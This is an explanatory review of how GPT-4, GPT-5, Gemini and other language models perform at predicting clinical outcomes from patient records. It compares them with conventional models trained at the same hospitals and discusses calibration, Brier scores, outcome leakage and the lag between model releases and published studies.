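# How reliable are GPT-4 and other proprietary language models at clinical prediction?

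## What does it mean to ask a language model for a clinical prediction, and how is the answer scored?

A clinical prediction is an estimate of the probability that a patient has, or will develop, a defined outcome, given what clinicians know about that patient at a stated time. The reporting guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models for individual prognosis or diagnosis* separates diagnostic models, which concern an outcome that is already present, from prognostic models, which concern a future one. The Wells score, a diagnostic model, estimates the risk that a patient admitted with suspected deep vein thrombosis has the condition. QRISK3, a prognostic model, estimates a person's chance of developing cardiovascular disease within 10 years.

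A large language model is a neural network that its developer trains on a very large body of text, first to predict the next word and then to follow instructions. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and its main rivals are Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. All three are general-purpose, proprietary products. Customers can use them only through the owner's service, and the owner keeps the training data and the weights (the billions of numbers adjusted during training) private.

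A user can paste a patient's file into one of these products and ask how likely the patient is to die. This is attractive because, as Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, a community hospital may lack the data, computing power and staff to build its own prediction model, whereas a commercial language model needs no local training.

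### The usual way to build a prediction model

Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues (2024) describe the usual procedure in 13 steps in *Developing clinical prediction models*. Before using any data, the developers decide which patients the model is for, which outcome it predicts, who will use it and where, and what decision it should inform. The outcome needs a precise definition because, for example, death within 30 days of an operation and death within 60 days have different probabilities.

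The team then picks the predictors, which must be available when the prediction is made. A model that estimates risk at midnight can't use a blood result that arrives the next morning. Ordinary clinics may also never measure a predictor, even if it could be available in time. Efthimiou and colleagues cite a review of models for multiple sclerosis in which 44 of 75 relied on predictors that primary care or a standard hospital would be unlikely to collect.

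The team then takes past patients with recorded outcomes, fits the model to some of them (the training set) and checks it on others (the test set), because a model with many parameters can fit quirks of its training data and then fail on new patients. Mansmann and Ön (2025), in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, distinguish internal validation, which uses the same patient population that produced the model, from external validation, which uses patients from another place or period.

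Brown and colleagues built a model of this conventional kind to compare with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. They split the patients into ten groups and predicted the outcomes in each group with a model trained on the other nine, so no model was tested on patients it had been trained on. Such a model computes only one risk for one kind of patient. But its probabilities come from how often the outcome occurred among similar past patients, and the hospital can save the model and rerun it years later.

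### From a patient's record to a number

With a language model, the user skips the fitting step. They write the record out as text, add a question, send both as a prompt and extract a number from the reply.

Brown and colleagues did this for two tasks: predicting from nurses' emergency triage records whether a patient would go to an intensive care unit within 24 hours, and predicting whether an inpatient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center would go home within 24 hours. They drew 1,500 patients at random from each dataset and wrote each patient's structured record (the coded part of the file, such as age, vital signs and insurance type) in JSON, a plain-text format of labelled values. They replaced missing categories with a question mark and missing numbers with −1, so GPT-4 would have received a missing heart rate as −1. They reasoned that a busy clinician would not stop to estimate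 missing values statistically.

An invented prompt for the intensive care task might run as follows:

> Patient: female, 71. Arrived by ambulance. Triage at 14:20: heart rate 118, blood pressure 92/54, breathing rate 26, oxygen saturation 91% on room air, temperature 38.9 °C. Hospital stays in the past 365 days: 2. Estimate the probability that this patient will be transferred to an intensive care unit within 24 hours. Reply only with a number between 0 and 1.

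If the reply is 0.35, the researcher records a risk of 35% and moves on to the next patient.

This prompt is zero-shot, meaning that it contains no solved cases and nobody has trained the model on the task. The alternative is to put solved cases, called in-context examples, before the question. Brown and colleagues grouped patients by similarity and added the records and outcomes of the five patients closest to the one in question. They chose five because more brought no noticeable gain. In-context examples leave the model's weights unchanged, but a hospital needs some past cases with known outcomes to use them, which zero-shot prompting does not require. Researchers don't always keep to this distinction. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ClinicRealm*, a benchmark of 31 prediction methods, describe one GPT-4o result as zero-shot although the prompt used in-context learning.

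Extracting a risk estimate from a model's reply takes care. Brown and colleagues asked for a prediction together with the likelihood that it was correct. A reply of "no", 90% likely to be correct, corresponds to a risk of 10%, so researchers have to convert such replies before scoring them. Treating the 90% as the risk would make a low-risk patient look high-risk. Brown and colleagues also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each next word, to 0 to discourage extra text around the answer. Some replies contain no usable prediction. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5 almost always produced a valid answer, while smaller models often broke the requested format or wrote at such length that the service cut the reply off. Researchers who drop those patients without reporting it are scoring the model only on the cases it managed to answer.

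A language model also produces the 0.35 differently from a conventional model. It generates the number as text, and no step in the procedure ties that number to what happens to 100 similar patients. Only a comparison with real outcomes can show whether it behaves like a probability.

### Real patients and the moment of prediction

Many of those comparisons use MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, a collection of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Outside researchers can obtain the records under a data use agreement, so different teams can test different models on the same patients. Brown and colleagues took their triage task from the fourth version, MIMIC-IV, and Zhu and colleagues used both MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. The drawbacks are that one hospital has to represent all others, and that public data raise the risk of contamination,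 the presence of test material in a model's training data.

Zhu and colleagues spell out for each of their tasks what the model sees and when, and their list shows how much can hide under one label. "In-hospital mortality" appears in it three ways:

- From notes that doctors and nurses wrote in the first 24 hours after admission, the model estimates whether the patient will die later in the stay.
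- From structured data covering the whole stay, it estimates at the time of discharge whether the patient died during that stay.
- From the discharge summary, a document that clinicians write once the stay is over, it again estimates whether the patient died.

Only the task based on the first 24 hours is a prediction in the sense used here. The summary task has outcome leakage, because whoever wrote the text already knew the patient's outcome. Zhu and colleagues deleted words such as "expired" and "deceased" before the test, but they acknowledge that leakage remains. They reasonably call the summary task document classification. A reader who sees only "mortality, AUROC 97%" in an abstract cannot tell which task produced the figure.

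The outcome label also deserves scrutiny. In the ClinicRealm readmission task, which does look forward from the day of discharge, a patient who dies at home within 30 days counts as readmitted. Zhu and colleagues took this convention from earlier benchmarks. It is defensible, but it makes the task's "readmission risk" partly a risk of death.

### Scoring the answers

Suppose a model has stated a risk of death for five patients, of whom two died.

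| Patient | Outcome | Stated risk | Squared gap | At or above 0.45? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | died | 0.8 | 0.04 | yes |
| B | died | 0.4 | 0.36 | no |
| C | survived | 0.5 | 0.25 | yes |
| D | survived | 0.3 | 0.09 | no |
| E | survived | 0.1 | 0.01 | no |

A ward that uses a simple alarm has to choose a threshold. At 0.45, the alarm sounds for patients A and C. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome for whom the alarm sounds, here one of the two who died, or 1/2. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome for whom it stays silent, here two of the three survivors, or 2/3. Both depend on the threshold. Lowering it to 0.35 would also set off the alarm for patient B, raising sensitivity to 1 with no loss of specificity in this tiny group. In a larger group, raising sensitivity this way nearly always causes more false alarms.

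AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome received a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting as half. Two deaths and three survivors make six pairs. Patient A, who died, received a higher risk than all three survivors. Patient B, who also died, received a higher risk than D and E but a lower one than C. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

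AUROC measures only how well the predicted risks rank patients. If every risk in the table were halved, so that patient A gets 0.4 and patient E gets 0.05, the AUROC would still be 5/6, but no patient would reach the 0.45 threshold and the alarm would miss both deaths. The halved risks are poorly calibrated. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the outcome occurs, so among patients with a stated risk of 30%, about 30 in 100 should have the outcome. The crudest check compares the average risk with the outcome rate. The original five risks average 0.42, close to the death rate of 0.40, while the halved risks average 0.21. With far more than five patients, a calibration curve can make this comparison at each level of risk, and expected calibration error can summarize it as one number, the average gap over groups of similar predictions.

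The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting death as 1 and survival as 0:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (stated risk − outcome)²

The squared gaps for the five patients add up to 0.75, and dividing by five gives a Brier score of 0.15, where lower is better. Halving each predicted risk raises the Brier score to about 0.22 but doesn't change the AUROC.

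The natural comparison for a score of 0.15 is the score of a forecaster who knows nothing about individual patients and gives everyone the base rate p, the share of all patients who have the outcome. The squared gap is (1 − p)² for the fraction p of patients who have the outcome and p² for the remaining 1 − p. The average is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). With two deaths in five patients, p is 0.4 and this forecaster scores 0.24, so 0.15 is a real improvement. If 2% of patients have the outcome, the same approach scores 0.0196, which looks excellent even though its AUROC is 0.5.

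On the MIMIC-IV triage task, Brown and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.06 for zero-shot GPT-3.5 and 0.219 for zero-shot GPT-4. Lower scores are better, so GPT-3.5 looks much better by this measure, but its AUROC was 0.517, barely distinguishable from guessing, against 0.602 for GPT-4. If six patients in a hundred went to intensive care, a program that predicted zero risk for everybody would also have a Brier score of 0.06. Brown and colleagues interpret the Brier score as a measure of calibration, with 0 as perfect calibration, which is only partly right because the score also penalises a failure to tell patients apart. Predicting the base rate p for every patient is perfectly calibrated on average but still scores p(1 − p). Readers can judge a model from its AUROC, a calibration curve and the base rate, but they can learn very little from a Brier score alone when the outcome is rare.

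### What a customer can and cannot inspect

All these measures need only the stated risks and the outcomes, so an outsider can apply them to a proprietary model as easily as to any other. Explaining a bad score is much harder, because the customer sees only the prompt, the reply, the name of the product and a few settings. The customer cannot examine the weights to find out why the model gave patient B a risk of 0.4, or check the training data directly to see which hospitals, countries or patient groups the model learnt from and whether the test patients were among them. Brown and colleagues say they examined calibration so closely because people outside the company cannot inspect the architecture or the training data and can judge the model only by its outputs.

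The serving system, which is everything between the customer and the model, is also hidden. It can include instructions that the provider adds before the user's text, safety filters, and software that decides which machine, or even which model, handles a request. The version a user gets can depend on how they reach the model. Developers who connect through a programming interface can often request a snapshot, a dated version that the provider promises not to change. A doctor typing into a chat window usually gets whatever the provider is currently running under the product's name.

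Developers have been disclosing less about their models. Their average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades how much they disclose, fell from 58 to 40, according to the 2026 AI Index as cited in *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026).

### What the published studies tested

Most research on language models in medicine has little to do with clinical prediction. A systematic review of 519 evaluations from January 2022 to February 2024 found that only 5% used data from real patient care. The rest relied on material such as exam questions and invented cases. The most common task, at 44.5%, was testing medical knowledge, for instance with licensing exam questions. Nearly all the evaluations (95.4%) measured accuracy, but only 1.2% measured calibration and uncertainty. The early research therefore provides almost no evidence on whether patients given a 35% risk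 of an outcome go on to have it about 35% of the time.

More recent reviews found a larger share of studies using real patient data. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) identified 4,609 studies up to September 2025, of which 1,048 (23%) used real patient data. Some of the rise from 5% may come from differences in how the reviews classified studies. Only 19 of the 1,048 were prospective randomised trials, and at least a quarter of all 4,609 studies had a sample size below 30, which is too small to assess calibration. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, a 2025 review of 187 studies, found that a similar share (24.1%) used real patient data and that 2.7% examined calibration and uncertainty.

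Medical journals publish more slowly than companies release new models. In May 2026, Gringras and Salahshoor described the frontier as GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Now, in December 2026, the strongest publicly available models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. *Performance Evaluation and Implications of Large Language Models in Radiology Board Exams* was published in January 2025 but tested model versions from November and December 2023, and it lists this delay among its limitations.

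Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measured this lag across 11,628 PubMed records from January 2023 to June 2026. For the 5,775 records where they could compute it, they took the newest model each study mentions and calculated how old it was when the study came out. The mean age rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026. These figures probably understate the lag, because a study that names only "GPT-4" is treated as if it used the most recent GPT-4 release available when it came out.

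Randomised trials, the strongest kind of evidence, have the longest lag between a model's release and the study's publication of any empirical design. The median trial tested a model that was 21 months old by publication. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that 62% of the trials had tested a model family whose developer had already stopped releasing new versions. Trials of families still in development had no extra lag, so the extra lag seems to come mainly from testing discontinued families rather than from slow trial procedures. That comparison included only 22 trials, so it cannot rule out a smaller effect of slow procedures.

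Most of the published research covers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field*, a 2024 review of 142 studies, found that GPT-3.5 made up 52% of the models tested and GPT-4 another 30%. Bin Tareaf and colleagues still counted 2,070 records naming GPT-3.5 or ChatGPT in their much later collection. The pattern is the same in intensive care, where much of the work on predicting death takes place. *Large Language Models in Critical Care Medicine* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gathered 41 studies up to August 2025, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o appear in them far more often than any competing model.

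Readers often cannot tell which model produced a result. Bin Tareaf and colleagues looked in titles and abstracts for a version, an access date or a similar identifier, and found one in 67.8% of the records that name a model, but in only half of the randomised trials. Gringras and Salahshoor, whose audit covers law, coding, education and science as well as medicine, found that 18.4% of full-text papers state when the researchers ran the test. They estimate that about half of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the model tested. They also estimate that the median paper's model scored 10.45 points below the best one available at the time of testing on an index of model capability. However, most of the testing dates behind that figure are themselves estimates. Among the 746 papers that state the date and tested a model with an index score, the gap is 3.52 points.

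Zhu and colleagues' benchmark is one of the more current sources on clinical prediction from real records. It appeared in April 2026, and the newest proprietary model it includes is GPT-5, released in August 2025.

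## How well do they predict outcomes from patient records, compared with models trained for the task?

When the input is a structured record, a conventional model trained on enough of a hospital's own patients nearly always ranks new patients by risk better than a general-purpose language model does. Language models compare more favourably on clinical notes, where recent ones may even be ahead, but the test sets are too small to be sure.

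### GPT-4 against trees trained at the same hospital

Brown and colleagues found the widest gap. On the discharge task, their gradient-boosted trees reached an AUROC of 0.847 and GPT-4 reached 0.629. On the intensive care task, the trees reached 0.894 and GPT-4 reached 0.602. GPT-3.5 hardly did better than guessing on either task (0.537 and 0.517). Adding five solved cases to the prompt raised GPT-4's AUROC by less than 0.01 on each task.

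GPT-4 trailed by more on the intensive care task than on the discharge task, even though the discharge task was hard for a model without local training. Apart from the day of the week and a few demographic details, the discharge predictors were 15 features from the hospital's audit logs, which automatically record who opened or changed a patient's file. The meaning of a burst of log entries depends on how staff at Vanderbilt use their software. The trees could learn this from past cases, while GPT-4 had at most five examples. The intensive care task used age, vital signs, means of arrival and earlier hospital stays, which mean much the same anywhere.

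On that second task GPT-3.5 had a far better Brier score than GPT-4 (0.06 against 0.219) despite its near-random ranking, and the published figures are enough to work out why. Suppose a forecaster's stated risks f have nothing to do with who has the outcome, and the base rate is p. The expected score then splits into two parts:

Brier score = p(1 − p) + average of (f − p)²

The first part is the score for giving everyone the base rate, p, and the second is a penalty for departing from it. GPT-3.5 comes close to giving everyone the base rate, so p(1 − p) can't be much above 0.06, which means the base rate is at most about 6.4%. A well-calibrated model that ranks patients well must score below p(1 − p), and the trees scored 0.042, so the base rate is above 4.4%.

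Within those limits, GPT-3.5's stated risks were typically within 13 percentage points of the base rate, which fits a model that predicted "no" for almost every patient. GPT-4's penalty was at least 0.16, the square of 0.4, so its stated risks typically missed the base rate by 40 points or more. A risk can't be 40 points below a base rate of 6%, so GPT-4 must have greatly overestimated the risk for many patients. It separated sicker from less sick patients slightly better than GPT-3.5 did, but the overestimates worsened its Brier score.

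Giving GPT-4 solved cases as examples improved its Brier score from 0.219 to 0.152 but barely changed its AUROC, so it probably learned that transfers to intensive care are rare and learned little about which patients need one. The examples raised GPT-3.5's AUROC from 0.517 to 0.608 but worsened its Brier score to 0.078. On the discharge task, GPT-4's Brier score was 0.251, about the same as predicting 50% for every patient. Recalibration, which rescales a model's probabilities afterwards, can shrink exaggerated risks but doesn't change how the model ranks patients.

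Brown and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.592 to 0.612 for GPT-4's AUROC on the intensive care task, which is too narrow for a test on 1,500 patients, of whom perhaps 80 had the outcome. The interval seems to describe the average of the 30 random resamples they drew, not the uncertainty from testing a limited number of patients. That uncertainty is about ±0.07 by a standard approximation. The gap between GPT-4 and the tree-based models is four times as large, so chance is unlikely to explain it, but GPT-4's improvement when shown solved cases could be due to chance.

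GPT-4 did win on fairness. Brown and colleagues compared patients by race (white or not), age (under 50 or not) and sex, using two measures:

- Average absolute odds difference is the mean of two gaps between groups: the gap in the share of true cases that a model flags, and the gap in the share of non-cases that it flags.
- Statistical parity difference is the gap in how often the model flags members of each group at all.

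Zero-shot GPT-4 was significantly fairer than the tree-based models in all 12 comparisons, and in 10 of 12 when the prompt included solved cases. GPT-3.5 was fairer in six. This is a weak reason to prefer GPT-4, because its predictions were not much better than chance, and a program that flags patients at random flags the same share of every group and gets a perfect score of zero on both fairness measures. Brown and colleagues also suspect that GPT-4's fairness reflects its poor predictions, since it predicted worse than the tree-based models for every group.

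They also tested how performance changes when a hospital blurs or removes personal details before sending a record to an outside company. On the intensive care task, the trees' AUROC stayed between 0.892 and 0.894, even with all demographic data removed. GPT-4's AUROC rose from 0.602 to 0.633 with mild blurring and was 0.601 with the data removed. When the prompt included solved cases, removing the data lowered GPT-4's AUROC from 0.610 to 0.530.

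### Newer models on structured records

GPT-4 is long out of date, but Zhu and colleagues tested newer models in April and September 2025. These included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model that works through intermediate steps before answering. They also tested DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

The prompts for the structured tasks on MIMIC-IV listed the last value of each day for 17 physiological variables. The more elaborate prompts added units and normal ranges. The best conventional model for in-hospital mortality was AdaCare, a neural network designed for hospital time series. It was trained on 8,750 patients and reached an AUROC of 0.943, compared with 0.860 for GPT-4o and 0.813 for GPT-5. On readmission within 30 days, GPT-5 scored 0.657, compared with 0.825 for a conventional neural network. The readmission gap matters more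 because the mortality task includes measurements from the patient's last day.

Zhu and colleagues also trained the conventional models on only ten patients, five with the outcome and five without, to imitate a hospital with almost no data. AdaCare then fell to 0.800, below both OpenAI models. Training a conventional model typically takes hundreds or thousands of patients, but developers working on rare diseases or the design of drug trials may have only a few tens, as Bigan and Dufour (2026) point out in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*.

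GPT-4o's win over the ten-case models is less certain than it looks, though. It scored 0.860 with solved cases in its prompt and 0.762 without them. In an earlier version of the benchmark, Zhu and colleagues report standard deviations of about 0.04 for GPT-4o's result and 0.06 for AdaCare's ten-case result, and the lead is 0.06. Most hospitals also have more than ten past patients and fewer than 8,750. The benchmark compares only those two extremes, so it doesn't show which method would be better for a hospital with 300 cases.

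The same tables contain a questionable result that favours the language models. With the full training data, the tree-based methods CatBoost and XGBoost reached only 0.712 and 0.646 on MIMIC-IV mortality, far below GPT-4o. Yet *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (Gupta, Delaney and Russo, 2026) reports 0.868 for XGBoost on hospital mortality in the same database, using counts of thousands of diagnosis, drug and test codes. The tasks differ in detail, but the size of the gap suggests that the benchmark's 17 variables, or the way the tree-based models received them, limited those models' performance. The neural networks are a fairer comparison, and they clearly outperform GPT-4o and GPT-5.

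The benchmark's second dataset covers 485 Covid-19 patients from Tongji Hospital in Wuhan. Predicting death in this dataset is too easy to separate good models from mediocre ones. CatBoost scored 0.994 after training on ten cases, and GPT-4o scored 0.968 with the simplest prompt.

GPT-4o was much less accurate than CatBoost at predicting length of stay in the same patients. Its estimates of the days remaining were off by 14.6 days on average, in a group whose whole stay averaged about seven days. CatBoost was off by 3.1 days with full training and 4.1 days after ten cases. A model can rank patients by severity from general medical knowledge, but that knowledge doesn't include how long a particular hospital keeps people in a particular epidemic. *Applications of generative artificial intelligence in outcome prediction in intensive care medicine* (Stamm, Bader-El-Den and colleagues, 2025) describes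 a similar failure in a study of surgical patients, where GPT-4 Turbo's estimates of time in intensive care had the same average error, 1.1 days, as a baseline that ignored the patient's details.

### Clinical notes

Zhu and colleagues' most interesting result comes from the test on first-day notes, their only real forecast of mortality. They compared GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with BERT-style models, which are older, smaller language models that researchers fine-tune, or train further, for a single task. The best of the BERT-style models, GatorTron, reached an AUROC of 0.880. Without fine-tuning, GPT-5 reached 0.898 and DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.908.

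Zhu and colleagues conclude from their results on notes that leading language models now "decisively outperform" fine-tuned BERT models. The evidence on this task is too weak to support that conclusion. The test set had only 200 patients, 20 of whom died. If a model ranks one of those 20 patients in the middle of the survivors instead of above them all, its AUROC drops by 0.025, which is more than GPT-5's lead of 0.018 over GatorTron. By the usual approximation, an AUROC of 0.90 from a sample like this has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.81 to 0.99.

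The fine-tuned models were also limited to less text than the prompted models. Zhu and colleagues cut the fine-tuned models' input off at 512 tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text), which is about a page, while the prompted models could take up to 8,192. GatorTron had the advantage that its developers had trained it on MIMIC-III notes before it was fine-tuned, though nobody outside OpenAI can rule out that GPT-5's training data also contained some of them. With no training for the task, GPT-5 did about as well as a fine-tuned model that received at most the first page. That is still far better than GPT-4 did with triage records, and GPT-5 needs no local data.

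Scores on discharge summaries are higher still, but they are the weakest evidence of predictive ability because of outcome leakage. For mortality, GPT-5 reached 0.976, DeepSeek-V3.1 0.979 and o3-mini-high 0.975. In the earlier version of the benchmark, Gemma-3-4B, a Google model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 0.966 on the summaries, above GPT-4o's 0.940, but only 0.635 on the structured records with a basic prompt. Such a small model scoring close to the leaders suggests that the leakage is strong. GatorTron scored 0.915, but the cut at 512 tokens matters here too, because a summary usually describes the patient's final condition near its end.

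Readmission within 30 days is a forecast, and here the language models beat GatorTron by a wide margin. o3-mini-high scored 0.876 and GPT-5 scored 0.863, against GatorTron's 0.760. With 53 readmissions in the test set, chance is an unlikely explanation. But the labels look strange, because all 200 test patients have one for readmission, including the 17 who died in hospital. If the rule that counts death within 30 days as readmission covers them too, nearly a third of the "readmissions" are patients whose summary describes how they died. That would favor models that treat every sign of death as high risk over models that reason that a dead patient can't come back. It might explain why DeepSeek-R1, one of the best models on mortality, scored just 0.582 on readmission in Zhu and colleagues' earlier tests. Ranking those 17 patients as the least likely to be readmitted would be enough to lower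 a model's score from 0.86 to 0.58.

Adding the structured record to the discharge summary made GPT-5's predictions worse. Its AUROC fell from 0.976 with the summary alone to 0.920 with both for mortality, and from 0.863 to 0.738 for readmission. The order and layout of the two parts also changed the results. Neural networks that learnt how to combine the two sources did not show the same decline. The best of them reached 0.956 for mortality, slightly above AdaCare's 0.943 from structured data alone. Zhu and colleagues therefore warn against putting everything known about a patient into one long prompt. The warning is sensible, but the evidence comes from summaries that contain the outcome, so almost any addition could only make the predictions worse. It is not known whether adding vital signs would also worsen predictions from first-day notes.

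### What clinicians found in the explanations

Zhu and colleagues asked the models to explain their predictions, and five clinicians reviewed explanations for 100 patients, 25 from each of four tasks. They reviewed the best-scoring model for each task, so the results mix OpenAI's models with open ones. For predictions from discharge summaries, the clinicians rated the explanations' accuracy and safety at 4.30 out of 5 for mortality and 2.80 for readmission, on a scale that started at 1. The two structured tasks scored 3.41 and 3.60. The clinicians knew each patient's real outcome when they gave their ratings, which tends to make a correct prediction look well reasoned.

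Of the 100 patients, 15 were true positives, 24 true negatives, 60 false positives and one a false negative, so the models flagged 75 patients and were wrong about 60 of them. These were the best models in the benchmark, with AUROCs as high as 0.98 on one of the four tasks. A model can rank patients well and still produce this many false positives if it overestimates the risk for nearly everyone, as GPT-4 did in Brown and colleagues' study.

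Clinicians found a factual error in 28% of the false positives, such as an illness that the record doesn't mention, and unwarranted confidence in 13%. They found very few faults in the correct predictions. Zhu and colleagues also report flawed logic in the false negatives, saying that models name the right risk factors but underestimate their combined weight. Their table gives the rate as 100%, but that figure comes from one patient, so it can't support a claim about how language models miss dangerous cases.

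Zhu and colleagues, like Brown and colleagues, found that zero-shot language models treated groups by age, sex and race more equally than many conventional models, some of which amplified differences in the training data. Random guessing is a less likely explanation here, because the better language models ranked patients well. But the sample is too small for a reliable comparison. An even split of the 17 deaths between men and women leaves eight or nine in each group, so a single patient changes the share of deaths caught by more than 10 percentage points.

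### Measurements over time

Intensive care data arrive at irregular intervals. Heart rate may be recorded every hour, but lactate only when someone orders a test. In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, the newest proprietary model in any of these comparisons, on two public datasets of such records. They asked the model to state a probability, without training it for the task or showing it solved cases.

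On the first dataset, where the task is to predict death in hospital, GPT-5.1 reached an AUROC of 0.839 and the best specialised neural network reached 0.878. On the second, where the task is to predict whether sepsis will begin within six hours, GPT-5.1 reached 0.722 and GRU-D, a specialised network from 2018, reached 0.897. The gap looks even wider on the area under the precision-recall curve, which focuses on rare outcomes and summarises the share of a model's alarms that are correct as the alarm threshold changes. For sepsis, GPT-5.1 scored 0.093 on this measure and GRU-D scored 0.566, where random guessing would score the base rate, the share of cases in which sepsis occurs.

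Textbook knowledge probably helps more with predicting death than with predicting sepsis. Medical textbooks explain that a comatose patient with failing kidneys may die. Predicting sepsis within the next six hours depends on small shifts in several measurements at once, and a model needs training on many real cases to learn which shifts matter.

Language models can also learn to predict outcomes from patient records. Jang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and its AUROC rose from 0.697 to 0.873 for death and from 0.566 to 0.893 for sepsis. It ended up scoring well above GPT-5.1, which had written the sample explanations used in its training. Gupta and colleagues found a similar improvement on four MIMIC-IV tasks with another open model, Mistral-7B. Its AUROC was between 0.528 and 0.627 zero-shot, and between 0.775 and 0.932 after training on patient records, when it beat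 XGBoost on all four tasks. Replacing the plain-language names of diagnoses and tests with bare codes lowered its AUROC for death in intensive care from 0.887 to 0.772, so the model's medical knowledge was useful once it had been trained on local records. Mistral-7B is small and old, so its zero-shot scores are little guide to GPT-5's performance. But both experiments suggest that general-purpose models do worse mainly because they have not been trained on patients with known outcomes, and that being a language model is not a handicap in itself.

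Jang and colleagues also found that asking for an explanation before the answer can make a model worse at ranking patients. They gave the records of 3,228 MIMIC-III patients to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and recorded the probability it internally assigned to "yes" or "no". When the model answered directly, its confidence varied between 50% and 100%. When it wrote out its reasoning first, its confidence never fell below 99.98%, which is almost useless for ranking patients. In 72% of cases, the reasoning ended with a verdict such as "this patient is likely to die", and the answer matched it. Users of proprietary models mostly work with a number the model states rather than this internal probability, so the effect on them may be smaller.

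Jang et al. didn't run GPT-5.1 on MIMIC because the data use agreement, as they read it, forbids sending the records to outside language model services. Brown et al. and Zhu et al. sent their records to OpenAI models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, with safeguards for patient data. Researchers who read the agreement as Jang et al. do can test only open models on MIMIC, the most widely used dataset in the field.

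### Studies in which the language model kept up or won

Three studies with real patients found more favorable results. Amacher, Arpagaus and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction of outcomes after cardiac arrest by a generative artificial intelligence model*, studied 713 patients who reached intensive care in Basel after a cardiac arrest, of whom 309 died in hospital. They gave ChatGPT-4 sixteen facts about each patient, such as age, minutes without a heartbeat and whether the pupils reacted to light. Its AUROC for predicting death was 0.85, compared with 0.81 to 0.84 for three established bedside scores. Its average predicted risk of death was 44%, close to the actual rate of 43%.

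The sample is large for this field, and it is fair to read the result as parity. But the task was easier than it sounds, for two reasons. First, Amacher and colleagues chose the sixteen facts because the bedside scores already use them, so earlier research had identified what matters. Second, most deaths among patients who survive the first resuscitation follow a decision to withdraw life support. Doctors base that decision partly on the same facts, so a model can score well by predicting what the doctors will decide.

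The stroke study is much smaller. *GPT-4 as a Clinical Decision Support Tool in Ischemic Stroke Management* (Shmilovitch, Katson and colleagues, 2025) tested a November 2023 version of GPT-4 on the emergency records and scan reports of 100 patients in Haifa, 13 of whom died within 90 days. GPT-4 reached 0.89 (95% interval 0.81 to 0.98), compared with 0.77 for PREMISE and 0.70 for PRACTICE, two prediction models from other research groups. The difference from PREMISE was not statistically significant. GPT-4's risk estimates were far too high, averaging 31.5% for survivors and 55.1% for those who died. That works out to about 35% for the whole group, of whom 13% died.

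The third study is the most useful to a hospital deciding what to install, partly because some of the same researchers had reported GPT-4's poor results a year earlier. In *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction*, Liu, Brown and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which patients sent home from an emergency department would return and be admitted within nine days. They used 100,000 visits from Weill Cornell Medicine in New York and 10,000 from Vanderbilt. Only about 1% of the visits led to such a return. The language model summarised each visit from the notes and the structured record, then estimated the risk.

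In New York, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.746 with three solved cases of each kind in the prompt, and CatBoost scored 0.723, a difference just significant at the 5% level (p = 0.044). With no solved cases in the prompt, Gemini scored 0.703, lower than CatBoost. At Vanderbilt, GPT-5 mini scored 0.789 and logistic regression, the simplest conventional method, scored 0.799. The Vanderbilt sample had so few returns that the interval around this difference runs from 0.18 in favour of logistic regression to 0.07 in favour of GPT-5 mini, which is too wide to show that the two perform equally well.

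Even in the New York study, Gemini's advantage over CatBoost was slim. Liu and colleagues tried several models and numbers of solved cases, so a p-value of 0.044 for the best combination is weak evidence. In a test set with 231 returns, CatBoost caught 38 that Gemini missed, and Gemini caught 30 that CatBoost missed. CatBoost therefore found more of the patients at the alarm thresholds in that analysis, despite its lower AUROC. Gemini needed about 17,600 tokens and 1.4 seconds per visit, compared with roughly a millisecond for CatBoost. About a quarter of Gemini's summaries contained at least one clinical fact that the record did not support.

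### Why the results disagree

| Study and outcome | Language model (AUROC) | Comparator (AUROC) | Did the comparator learn from the same patient population? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, transfer to intensive care | GPT-4 (0.602) | Gradient-boosted trees (0.894) | Yes |
| Zhu and colleagues, death, structured record | GPT-5 (0.813) | AdaCare (0.943) | Yes |
| Zhu and colleagues, death, first-day notes | GPT-5 (0.898) | GatorTron (0.880) | Yes, but it read at most 512 tokens |
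| Jang and colleagues, sepsis | GPT-5.1 (0.722) | GRU-D (0.897) | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues, return admission, New York | Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.746) | CatBoost (0.723) | Yes, but without the notes |
| Liu and colleagues, return admission, Vanderbilt | GPT-5 mini (0.789) | Logistic regression (0.799) | Yes, but without the notes |
| Amacher and colleagues, death after cardiac arrest | ChatGPT-4 (0.85) | PROLOGUE score (0.84) | No |
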